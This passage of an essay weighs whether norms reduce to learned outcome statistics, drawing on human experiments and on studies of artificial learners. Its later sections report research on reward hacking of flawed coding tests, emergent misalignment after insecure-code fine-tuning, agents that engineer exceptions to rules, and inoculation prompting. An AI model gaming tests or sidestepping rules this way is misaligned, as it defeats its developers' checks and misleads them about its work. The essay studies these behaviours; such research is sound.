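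A traveller with no money could get home by sneaking onto a train without a ticket. For someone who counts only money, this may be the best option. A pure outcome learner would assign it a value and have no reason to deny that it is an option. Someone who has ruled out dishonest options, like the courier who never considers a route across private ground, might well say "she can't" before thinking about it.

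However, the experiment measured judgements of possibility, not choices. "She can't" is also ambiguous, and people under pressure may slip from meaning "she mustn't" to meaning "it couldn't happen". Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024), in *Normativity*, mention evidence that young children don't yet clearly separate the two senses, so the hurried adults may have been falling back on an early way of thinking. That might have little to do with how adults decide.

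A more serious difficulty is that an option can fail to come to mind even when no norm excludes it. *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value Representation* (Adam Morris, Phillips, Karen Huang and Cushman, 2021) reports nine experiments with nearly 4,000 people. The options that came to mind were those that had generally worked well in the past, even when past success was irrelevant to the task. People then carefully compared only those few options. A rough average of past payoffs can therefore keep an option from coming to mind. The traveller may not think of fare-dodging because it has usually ended badly, or because she has never needed it. To show that a norm is responsible, an experimenter would need someone for whom the act used to work out well, such as a former fare-dodger who has come to think it wrong.

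In *Normality: Part Descriptive, Part Prescriptive* (2017), Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe asked some people for the average amount of various things, such as hours of television watched in a day, others for the ideal amount, and others for the normal amount. The normal amount tended to fall between the average and the ideal, whereas someone who had learned only frequencies would give the average. When people learned about an unfamiliar category, they also merged what was common and what was good into one notion of normality.

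Bear, Knobe, Cushman and two colleagues later proposed in *What Comes to Mind?* (2020) that the chance that an amount comes to mind is roughly proportional to how common it is multiplied by a weight for how good it is. Suppose 20% of people watch one hour of television, 30% watch two and 50% watch three, and the weights for goodness are 3, 2 and 1. The average amount watched is 2.3 hours. Multiplying each share by its weight gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, so the average amount that comes to mind is about 1.9 hours.

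These studies give good evidence that frequency alone doesn't determine what people treat as normal. But the other factor is a grade, which a reward function can supply. The formula doesn't rule out any amount, and if a bad practice becomes common enough, it will come to mind often and may start to seem normal. The studies support an evaluative standard in addition to frequencies, but they provide little evidence about a deontic one.

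### Changing compliance without changing the norm

In *Changing Social Norm Compliance with Noninvasive Brain Stimulation* (2013), Christian Ruff, Giuseppe Ugazio and Ernst Fehr applied a weak current through the scalp that made the right lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, either more or less excitable. During the stimulation, participants received money and decided how much to pass to another player, who could punish an unfair transfer in some rounds but not in others.

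Stimulation that made the region more excitable raised transfers under threat of punishment and lowered voluntary ones, and stimulation that made it less excitable had the opposite effects. Neither kind changed what participants considered fair or the punishment they expected.

A learner that cared only about its own money would pass on nothing when the other player was powerless. Under threat, it would pass on just enough that giving less would lose it more in punishment than it saved, and it would change that amount only if it expected a different punishment. People gave money even when the other player was powerless, and they changed what they gave under threat although their expectations hadn't changed.

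The current changed people's compliance with the norm but not their knowledge of it, so the study separates the two. This counts against the simplest reductive account, on which compliance depends only on the sanctions a person expects. A more careful reductionist would say that the current changed the *weight* people gave to punishment and to the other player's share. Similarly, the courier's estimate of how often the shortcut crosses private ground could stay at 30% while the penalty for a crossing rose from 25 to 40. The opposite effects on voluntary and enforced transfers suggest that the brain has no single mechanism for following norms, but a reward function can include two weights as easily as one.

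### The case for general-purpose learning

Several of these findings seem to call for specialized mental mechanisms. In 2006, Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed two inborn ones. The first detects the local norms and infers their content. The second stores them and makes people want to comply and to punish violators. Part of the evidence is that people share money with strangers in anonymous, one-off games and will pay to punish those who don't, although they gain nothing by it.

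Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that most of this equipment is general-purpose and that the specialized part is not inborn. She describes the *implicit* processes as inherited kinds of learning that occur in many species and do many other jobs. The *explicit* processes, which people use to state, discuss and justify norms, are specific to norms. In her account, children build these from reasoning and from thinking about other minds, with help from the people around them, like a gadget that each generation has to assemble again.

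She also objects to defining norm psychology as the processing of rules. Written rules are familiar, but unless people literally have sentences in their heads, it is unclear what makes a mental representation a rule rather than some other kind. She prefers to start from behaviour, that is, how people comply with norms, enforce them and comment on one another's conduct. The objection also applies to the rule-keeping courier. Anyone who says that this courier "has a rule" needs to explain what that means beyond the courier's refusing certain routes whatever they pay.

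Schmidt and Rakoczy place Heyes at the radical end of the debate, among those who think that people acquire norms by general associative and reinforcement learning. That description fits the implicit processes in her account but leaves out the explicit ones. The explicit processes matter here because an animal with only implicit ones could comply and perhaps retaliate, but couldn't say that a shortcut is wrong because the ground belongs to someone else.

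Whether norm learning is general or specialized is also a separate question from whether norms reduce to outcome statistics. An inborn module might only track sanctions, which would be fully consistent with reductionism. A general learner might acquire a standard that no record of outcomes contains, as Nichols's learners do when they count violations. Heyes's account helps the reductive side mainly by removing the objection that ordinary learning couldn't produce normative behaviour.

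*Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning might help explain people's aversion to harmful acts. A *model-based* learner predicts the results of each action and adds up their value. A *model-free* learner attaches a value to the action itself, based on how it has turned out before, and doesn't look ahead. Cushman suggests that the aversion is partly model-free, so an act can feel bad even when people expect no harm from it. In an earlier experiment by Cushman and colleagues, people who acted out violence that they knew to be harmless, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter, had a stronger bodily stress response than people who only watched.

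Such a learner behaves much like someone with a rule. Suppose a courier has been scolded so often that crossing private ground has a stored value of −25. The owner then moves abroad and the scolding stops. With a learning rate of 0.1, one crossing without a scolding would raise the stored value to −22.5, and seven would raise it to about −12. But the courier avoids crossing and so never discovers that the scolding has stopped, which means the aversion can last for years without any new punishment.

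This weakens the argument that people must have internalised a norm if they keep to it after the sanctions end. The argument is stronger for actions, like sharing toys, because a child who keeps sharing also keeps finding that no praise follows. When people avoid something, a stored penalty explains the persistence equally well. An experimenter could test this by having someone make many harmless crossings. The avoidance should then fade if it came from a stored penalty, but there is no reason for it to fade if it came from a judgement that the ground belongs to someone else.

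Nichols doubts that people learn many moral rules by reward and punishment, because telling a child the rule is much easier. May thinks people learn in both ways. Parents say "don't lie" but rarely list the exceptions, and children may learn that white lies are tolerated by noticing that nobody is punished for them. May's account is plausible, and it gives outcome statistics a secondary role in settling what a rule covers.

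### The cost of surprising other people

A different reductive proposal tries to explain the *feeling* of obligation. Jordan Theriault, Liane Young and Lisa Feldman Barrett (2021) set it out in *The Sense of Should*, which is a theoretical paper and not an experiment. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The brain constantly predicts what will happen next.
2. Prediction errors are costly, because the brain uses energy to process them and learn from them.
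3. People therefore try to keep their surroundings predictable.
4. Other people are a large part of those surroundings, and they are harder to predict when someone has surprised them.
5. So each person can save energy by doing what others expect, and the pressure to do so is the sense of "should".

An owner who finds a courier on private ground might shout, laugh, call the police or set a dog loose. A courier who stays on the road doesn't have to prepare for any of this. According to the theory, the courier can feel pressure to stay on the road without expecting a penalty, because even a friendly reaction is a burden if it is unpredictable. This is an advantage over theories based on reputation and punishment. It also explains why people feel bound by arbitrary customs that nobody enforces. Leibo and colleagues also derive conformity from prediction, but their theory doesn't involve minimizing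 any burden.

The theory has trouble explaining cases where people expect bad behaviour. If the owner has watched the courier cross every Saturday for a year, crossing again next Saturday would surprise the owner least. The courier might feel some pressure to cross, because people feel awkward about dropping a habit that others have got used to, but it would be odd to call this a sense that crossing is *right*. The theory also has trouble with unexpected kindness, which surprises people as much as an unexpected insult but rarely makes the kind person feel guilty.

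Theriault and colleagues don't claim that every moral feeling comes from this source, and they allow that people conform for several reasons. Their theory is attractive as an account of one kind of social pressure. To explain norms in general, it would have to distinguish what the owner *predicts* the courier will do from what the owner *demands*, and a count of surprises doesn't contain that distinction.

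### Getting used to low offers

The most direct evidence for the reductive side comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. In a one-off exchange, a learner that cares only about its own money accepts every offer above zero, however generous other offers have been. People often reject low offers, so they apparently judge offers by some standard of fairness.

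That standard changes with experience. In *Computational Substrates of Norms and Their Violations during Social Exchange* (2013), Ting Xiang, Terry Lohrenz and Read Montague got some people used to high offers and others used to low ones, then made both groups the same offers. The group used to low offers rejected fewer of these later offers. Brain activity in the ventral striatum and anterior insula tracked the gap between each offer and what an ideal statistical learner would have expected.

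A simple model of this behaviour has two parts. The responder keeps a reference point $f$, and after each offer $s$ moves it a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards that offer:

$$f_{\text{new}} = f + \varepsilon\,(s - f)$$

An offer is worth its amount, minus a penalty if it falls short of the reference point:

$$U(s) = s - \alpha \max(f - s,\, 0)$$

The responder accepts if $U(s)$ is at least zero, which is what rejection pays. Suppose the players divide 20, the responder begins by regarding 10 as fair, $\alpha$ is 1.5, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, and every offer is 4:

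| Offers of 4 so far | Reference point | Lowest acceptable offer | Response to the next offer of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Reject |
| 3 | 7.1 | 4.2 | Reject |
| 4 | 6.5 | 3.9 | Accept |
| 8 | 5.0 | 3.0 | Accept |

After four bad offers, the responder accepts the fifth. The model re-encodes a norm of fairness using only a running average and a penalty. It also passes a test of changed circumstances, because it predicts how acceptance will shift when the offers do. People's standards in this game seem to drift with the evidence, which challenges the objection that standards can't be treated as expectations because a real standard shouldn't drift that way.

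In *Do the Right Thing: But Only if Others Do So* (2009), Cristina Bicchieri and Erte Xiao asked participants to decide how much money to share with someone who had no say in the matter. Some learned what earlier participants had done, and some learned what earlier participants thought one ought to do. When the two conflicted, participants' beliefs about what others did predicted how much they gave. Their beliefs about what others approved of had no significant additional effect.

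But the penalty in the model isn't a statistic. A responder who used the running average of offers only as a forecast would still accept 4 out of 20 on the first round, since 4 is more than nothing. The penalty makes the average a standard that a proposer can fall short of. Past offers determine the level of that standard, but the modeller has to add the penalty for there to be a standard at all.

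It also isn't clear that the responder's idea of fairness has changed. Someone who accepts 4 out of 20 after a run of bad offers may now think that 4 is fair, or may think it as unfair as before but have given up hoping for better. In the brain stimulation study, compliance changed while beliefs about the norm did not. To separate adaptation from resignation, researchers therefore have to ask people what is fair as well as what they will accept. If both answers drop together, that supports the reductive account of this norm.

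### Learning a bad rule well

These experiments can tell us a lot about how norms work in people, including what information people use to infer a rule, whether they drop options early, and what makes them comply. They don't show whether a rule is good, even when someone has learned it faultlessly. Nichols argues that much of ordinary morality has "rational credentials", because people reach it by sound statistical inference. But as May objects, the evidence in that inference is mainly what parents and society treat as a violation. A girl who grows up where everyone approves of child marriage, and where adults scold only those who refuse it, will infer that refusing is forbidden. She has correctly learned what her neighbours forbid, and her reasoning is as good as that of the player who identifies the six-sided die.

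The children who objected to the puppet are a milder case. They insisted that there was a right way to push a broken snail shell, although there wasn't one. Since people can be convinced of a norm that doesn't exist, the strength of such a conviction can't be good evidence that a norm exists, let alone that it is justified.

Findings about how someone came to believe that an act is wrong can give them a reason to trust that belief less, as in Street's argument about evolution. But this argument needs a premise about what would make the act wrong, and measurements of reaction times or rejected offers don't provide one. The act may also be wrong for reasons that played no part in forming the person's belief.

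May gives an example of people changing a norm without simply learning a new one from authority. Over a few decades, many Americans who had disapproved of homosexuality came to accept it. Polls show the shift across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so younger generations replacing older ones can explain only a small part of it. May suggests that many people already loved and respected a child, friend or colleague who then came out as gay, and that they noticed they couldn't accept that person's relationship while condemning others just like it.

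Psychologists can study how people notice such inconsistencies and respond to them. But a father who accepts his daughter's relationship and condemns all similar ones could become consistent either by accepting the others or by condemning hers. An experiment might explain why most fathers choose acceptance, but showing that they are right to choose it requires an argument about how people ought to treat one another.

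## Experiments on artificial learners given the same rewards and different norms

An engineer can train two copies of a program on the same rewards and vary only what each copy learns about what is acceptable. Parents can't raise the same child twice, once with a rule and once without it. But a program's designers may have built in the standard that the experiment is supposed to detect.

### Learning rules by watching

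*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes a simulated world in which agents eat apples for reward. Apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, so some agent has to clean it, although cleaning earns no reward. Three experienced agents follow five rules. For example, agents may not take apples from one another's territory, and cleaners must clean the river when more than 30% of it is dirty. A newcomer starts with a list of 68 possible rules and watches the others for 300 steps.

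The newcomer assumes that the others pursue their own rewards within a shared set of rules. For each possible rule, it calculates how likely their actions would be if the rule held, and updates its belief in the rule. If an agent wants apples but walks past a ripe one on someone else's ground, a rule against taking it would explain why. Suppose the newcomer initially gives this rule a 5% chance, and an agent would pass such an apple 90% of the time with the rule and 20% without it. Each passed apple multiplies the odds by 4.5, so after four of them the newcomer is about 96% sure of the rule.

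In the experiment, the newcomer found most of the rules, but it also accepted many that didn't exist:

| Steps watched | Real rules that it found | Accepted rules that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

This is fast compared with programs that learn norms by trial and error, which need millions of steps. But the averages imply that the newcomer ended up with about 13 rules, only four of them real. Some of the false ones were harmless variants, because a duty to clean the river at 30% dirt implies a duty to clean it at 40%. Others were mistakes. For example, the newcomer sometimes inferred that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty and so nobody ever moved in those conditions.

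The newcomer also made the opposite mistake. Farmers had a duty to pay the cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner to do so and often failed, so after 300 steps the newcomer was only 40% confident that this duty existed. An observer can mistake a duty that is hard to fulfil for no duty, just as it can think people are obeying a ban when they have had no occasion to break it. The courier who crosses only on Saturdays poses much the same problem, but here it causes errors in a working program.

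By watching, the newcomer learned only what the rules were. Oldenburg and Tan supplied the motive to follow them by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward for each violation. In their general formula, the learner multiplies this penalty by its confidence in the rule. A courier who counts violations as penalties and is 60% sure that crossing is forbidden would then subtract 15 per crossing instead of 25, and would take the shortcut, which is worth 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 5.5. In the experiment, the newcomer instead ignored rules it was unsure of and faced a high penalty for breaking the rest. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that learning the motive matters less for machines, because designers can often build it in.

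So this is a useful re-encoding. With the same apples to eat, groups that followed the five rules collected more total reward than groups without rules, and fewer of their fields dried out. But the method doesn't guarantee sensible rules. Three newcomers who started together without any rules also came to share some, by treating one another's tentative compliance as evidence, and many of those rules served no purpose.

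### Obeying a rule while defeating its purpose

A learner can exploit the exceptions to a rule. Suppose couriers may cross private ground only when a parcel is running late. A courier who likes the shortcut can deliberately start late every morning, so that every crossing is permitted. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this *norm avoidance*. The agent never breaks the rule, but it creates the conditions under which the rule stops applying.

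Alcaraz noticed the problem while testing agents trained to respect norms. In one of the thesis's examples, a tram must keep to the speed limit unless it is behind schedule. It earns more by waiting at a stop for extra passengers, so it waits until it is late and then speeds. People did something similar during the Covid-19 lockdowns, when some adopted dogs partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks. Someone who had wanted a dog anyway did nothing questionable, so the judgment depends on why the exception came to apply.

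A penalty for violations doesn't stop the tram, because it never commits one. Alcaraz's remedies give the agent separate estimates of violations, of its use of exceptions that it caused itself, and of reward. The agent compares actions on these estimates in strict order of priority, like the lexicographic courier. It counts as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely. Alcaraz tried three versions on six small test cases:

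| What the agent does | Cases it gets right |
|---|---|
| Maximizes reward | 1 |
| Avoids violations first, then exceptions it caused, and only then seeks reward | 4 |
| Also prefers a route to its goal that needs no exception | 5 |
| Also uses an exception that it caused while pursuing another legitimate goal | 6 |

Alcaraz designed the cases and decided which behaviour was correct in each, which makes the perfect score less impressive. One verdict is open to dispute. A household leaves some of its share of communal energy to its neighbours, and this entitles it to buy energy that it can store until prices rise. Alcaraz thinks the household may buy and store this energy because its generosity was a goal in its own right, and suggests that anyone who disagrees use the version that scored five.

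Norm avoidance shows that a re-encoding can give the right verdict on every recorded act and still go wrong when the learner can influence the circumstances. A reductionist can point out that, in the remedies, the agent works out its responsibility from ordinary predictions about what its actions would lead to. But Alcaraz had to decide which goals excuse an exception and why an exception that the agent caused should count against it, because those predictions don't determine either.

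### The same code for a good reason

Language models allow a closer comparison because an experimenter can state a norm in words. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to make the answer in each example more probable. It uses no reward, so training two models on the same answers is the equivalent of giving two learners the same rewards.

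In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. Nobody had asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. On a test of truthfulness, they got only 47.4% of the questions right, fewer than before the fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues called this spread from a narrow task *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was most pronounced in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a version of the Chinese model Qwen designed for coding.

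Their most relevant control used the same flawed code, but the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. Since the flawed answers were identical, the flaws alone can't explain the misconduct. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate reason accounts for the code, so there is no need to assume bad intentions.

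In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found that although the legitimate reason for the code made a large difference to the models' general behavior, some misconduct remained tied to requests that resembled the training examples. They fine-tuned seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the classroom requests. The copies gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a question was worded like a request for class materials, 7.1% of their answers were misaligned. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

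### Permission to exploit a flawed test

*Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way that the designers didn't intend. For example, a model may pass the tests for a programming task without solving the task. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported on models they had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with flawed tests. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarizes the result as strong and consistent misalignment across all the team's evaluations, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. Three countermeasures worked: preventing the exploits, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable.

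In *inoculation prompting*, the trainer adds an instruction that requests or allows an unwanted behaviour, then removes it after training. The trainer hopes the model will learn whatever is useful in the examples without taking up the unwanted behaviour in general.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. They trained it on 103 coding problems with faulty tests and scored its misconduct as the average of ten scales. In five runs without permission to exploit the tests, the models that learned to do so scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With a prompt saying that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models still exploited the tests, but their scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to exploit them.

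This comparison addresses the question about as directly as possible. The tests gave the same rewards in both conditions, and the models learned to collect them in both, but much less misconduct followed when the prompt called the exploits acceptable. A record of rewards would not predict this difference. However, a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, and the prompt can change what it writes in them. The models may therefore have had different experiences even though the same rewards were available.

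Satvik Golechha and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, reproduced the Anthropic experiment with openly available models and, as Jose and Stastny report, found no measurable benefit from the prompt. The models reliably learned to exploit the tests, but broader misconduct appeared only in some models and some runs. This left the prompt little to prevent, so the result is weak evidence that permission makes no difference and better evidence that the whole pattern depends on the model and the details of training.

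### Inoculation without rewards

Supervised experiments avoid the problem of differing experiences because the trainer can keep every answer the same and change only the prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began with an example without moral content. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish, all-capitals answers to maths questions, and the model picked up both habits. When each training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

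Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example of insecure code greatly reduced the misconduct that spread to other topics, although the models still wrote insecure code. A more specific prompt, which said that the assistant's code often contained a subtle error, also worked. A similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors had no such effect.

Tan and colleagues explain this by surprise. Supervised training changes a model more when the answer in an example is improbable. If the model gives flawed code a probability of 1%, its surprise, in the usual logarithmic measure, is ln 100, or about 4.6. If the prompt raises the probability to 50%, the surprise is only ln 2, or about 0.7, and there is less pressure to change how the model behaves everywhere. In a further experiment they first taught a small model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked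 as an inoculation against Spanish, although the words have nothing to do with Spanish outside that training. (A matching experiment with Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.)

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, tested the method on four faults: code written only to pass the visible tests, reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with users who are wrong, and toxic replies. The method reduced all four without much loss of ability. Instructions unrelated to the fault did much worse. Prompts that brought out more of the fault before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases examined. In the fifth, none of the prompts brought out the fault, so the comparison could not predict which would protect best.

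The method's effect also depends on wording in ways that are hard to explain by what the prompt allows. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the tendency to agree with mistaken users, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was far less effective. Whether a prompt brings out the fault doesn't fully explain its effect either. Wichers and colleagues found one prompt that worked well without bringing out the fault, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to elicit the misconduct they named, possibly because the original model refused harmful requests.

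### Teaching the permission beforehand

If permission matters because of what the model believes about exploiting tests, teaching it the same belief before reinforcement learning should also work. To test this, Jose and Stastny generated about 56,000 documents (about 200 million *tokens*, which are words and parts of words) that presented exploits as helping developers find and fix faults in their tests. They trained Llama on these documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, then ran the same reinforcement learning without the permission in the prompt.

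The documents seemed to have worked. The model spoke well of exploiting tests when asked directly, applied the idea to related questions, and defended it more often than the original model did in debates and under hostile instructions. It also gave more favourable judgements of its own exploits. But after it had learned to exploit the tests, its misconduct was worse than that of models that had never seen the documents:

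| What the model learned about exploits | When | Misconduct after learning to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| They are acceptable here | In the prompt, during training | About the same as in models that never exploited the tests |
| They are compatible with good behaviour | In documents, before training | 0.37 to 0.55 |

There were five runs without the documents and four with them, and the two ranges don't overlap. Nine runs can be divided into groups of five and four in 126 ways, and the actual division gave the most extreme difference, so the *p*-value is 1/126, or 0.008, the lowest possible with so few runs. The models trained on the documents also scored higher on each of the ten scales.

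Part of the gap existed before the reinforcement learning, because the documents alone raised misconduct on one of the scales. The difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that scale out (*p* = 0.016). It was also not simply a result of more practice. These models began exploiting the tests sooner, but models in both groups ended up doing so almost every time and learned very little more after that.

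A second experiment shows that documents can influence what a model later learns from rewards. Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents saying that models which exploit tests tend to give consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Llama gave such answers much more often after training on these documents followed by the same reinforcement learning, but neither step had this effect alone. Llama had no strong prior association between exploits and consequentialism, whereas its training data presumably included many texts that associate cheating with bad character. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents on this scale can create a new association but can't undo an old one. They suggest that the first set of documents may even have strengthened the association between exploits and misconduct.

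The experiment covered only one model in one environment, and a larger or better-written set of documents might succeed. Even so, the result suggests that asking a learner about a norm may not be a reliable way to find out whether it has one. The documents changed the model's stated view but did not shift what it learned from its rewards in the intended direction. The brain stimulation study also found a gap between stated views and behavior, since stimulation changed how people complied with a norm without changing what they said about it.

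### Permission or a different author

One reading of these experiments is that what the learners learned from an exploit depended on whether it was allowed, just as the meaning of taking an apple depends on whether its owner consents. If so, this would be the clearest case yet of a standard changing what a learner takes from identical outcomes.

The other reading needs only statistics about text. A language model is trained on text by many kinds of authors, and it predicts what comes next partly from what kind of author seems to be writing. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1% to an assistant being malicious, 50% to a malicious assistant writing flawed code, and 1% to a decent one doing so. One piece of flawed code then raises the probability that the assistant is malicious to 34%, and a malicious assistant will also give bad medical advice. But if a teacher has asked for flawed code, both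 kinds of assistant will supply it, so the probability stays at 1%. Models don't literally do this calculation, but fine-tuning may have a similar effect.

Several results favour the author reading. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" prevents most of the spread from insecure code, though it doesn't make the code acceptable and if anything implies that it is wrong. Presumably the prompt already explains the code, so training changes the model's usual character less. Inoculation also works against speaking Spanish, which isn't forbidden. Tan and colleagues found that models could become misaligned from examples of harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. No norm of acceptability forbids these tastes, though they may suggest an odd sort of author.

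The failure of the documents counts against a simple version of the acceptability reading, according to which believing that exploits are acceptable should protect a model. It is also a problem for the author reading, because thousands of documents about well-behaved models that exploit tests should have made exploits less typical of badly behaved models. A defender of either reading can say that the documents were too few to outweigh everything the model had read before.

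Inoculation may also work for a reason unrelated to the prompt's meaning. A model may tie whatever it learns to any phrase that appears in all its training examples, and then behave normally when the phrase is missing. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke (2026) repeated several published experiments with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about the planet Venus. In the insecure-code experiment, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced the spread of misconduct. Replacing a fixed inoculation prompt with many rephrasings removed the protection, which should not happen if the protection comes from the prompt's meaning. But irrelevant prompts didn't suppress Spanish or capitals. Each data point also comes from a single training run. Riché and Warncke conclude that this effect explains part of the benefit of inoculation in at least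 some cases, but they can't tell how much.

Tests that restore the prompts support their suspicion. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on personal questions answered as Adolf Hitler would have, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the instruction, the inoculated models did so almost every time. They also did so at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", though this varied greatly between runs. A learner that had understood the instruction as permission would treat its opposite as a prohibition.

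Two later papers suggest the same thing. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) labels unwanted behaviour with an invented word and finds that prompts that negate the word often still bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) argues that similar wording does not fully explain which prompts do this, and looks instead at whether the model represents two prompts similarly internally. Such representations could reflect meaning, style or both.

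Results are better when models learn from answers they wrote themselves, as in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it had written under the inoculation prompt. Prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning then caused no misconduct. The exact training prompt still led to misaligned answers about 12% of the time, compared with 22% when another model had written the training answers. Qwen3 did not benefit in the same way.

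On balance, the author reading and the dull explanation together account for most of the supervised results. The case for acceptability is strongest in the reinforcement learning experiments, where the successful prompt said the conduct was acceptable. But those experiments didn't include a prompt that made exploits equally likely while condemning them, so they can't show that the permission mattered.

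### An experiment that would separate them

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, provide a useful model for a control. They trained a small version of Qwen to judge whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right, and rewarded it for agreeing with users even when they were wrong. Each prompt described how easily the evaluator was swayed. With accurate descriptions, the model later accepted 21.6% of wrong answers when told that the evaluator was strict. With the same descriptions shuffled at random, it accepted 47.6%, about the same as with no descriptions (47.9%). Merely adding words to the prompt therefore achieved nothing. (Accurate descriptions helped in only six of nine runs.)

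The rewards can explain this result, even though it looks like learning from a stated standard. Accepting a wrong answer earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the evaluator, while correcting it always earned 1. If the values between 0.5 and 1.5 were equally common, a model that ignored the descriptions would earn 1 on average either way and would have no reason to check the sum. A model that used accurate descriptions would earn more by correcting the user whenever the evaluator was fairly strict. Because the description helped predict the reward, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the standard from the effect of the rewards.

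To isolate it, an experimenter has to vary whether an act is allowed separately from whether it is expected. Suppose four groups of models learn from exactly the same flawed code, with different accounts of the programmer who wrote it:

| What the training prompt says | Spread of misconduct if acceptability matters | Spread if only the likely author matters |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws are allowed, and this programmer usually includes them | Little | Little |
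| Flaws are allowed, but this programmer almost never includes them | Little | Much |
| Flaws are forbidden, but this programmer usually includes them | Much | Little |
| Flaws are forbidden, and this programmer almost never includes them | Much | Much |

The results in the two middle rows would be decisive. Before training, the experimenter should check that the flawed code is about equally probable under the model in both "usually" conditions, and about equally improbable in the other two. The experimenter should word each prompt in thousands of ways, so that the model can't tie the misconduct to a phrase, and give another group irrelevant prompts. The answers have to be fixed in advance, because otherwise the prompts would change what the models learn from. After training, the experimenter should test the models with no prompt and with prompts that reverse the permission but keep most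 of the words.

The success of the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt suggests that the third row would show little spread, as the author reading predicts. If the third row showed much more spread than the first, that would be good evidence that permission has an effect that expectation does not. It would also count against Sarma's claim that optimization leaves no room for norms, though not decisively, since Sarma could call the result imitation. A reductionist could still reply that the model learned what "allowed" means from the statistics of human writing. That may well be true, but the writers already had norms, and the experiment can't show where they got them.
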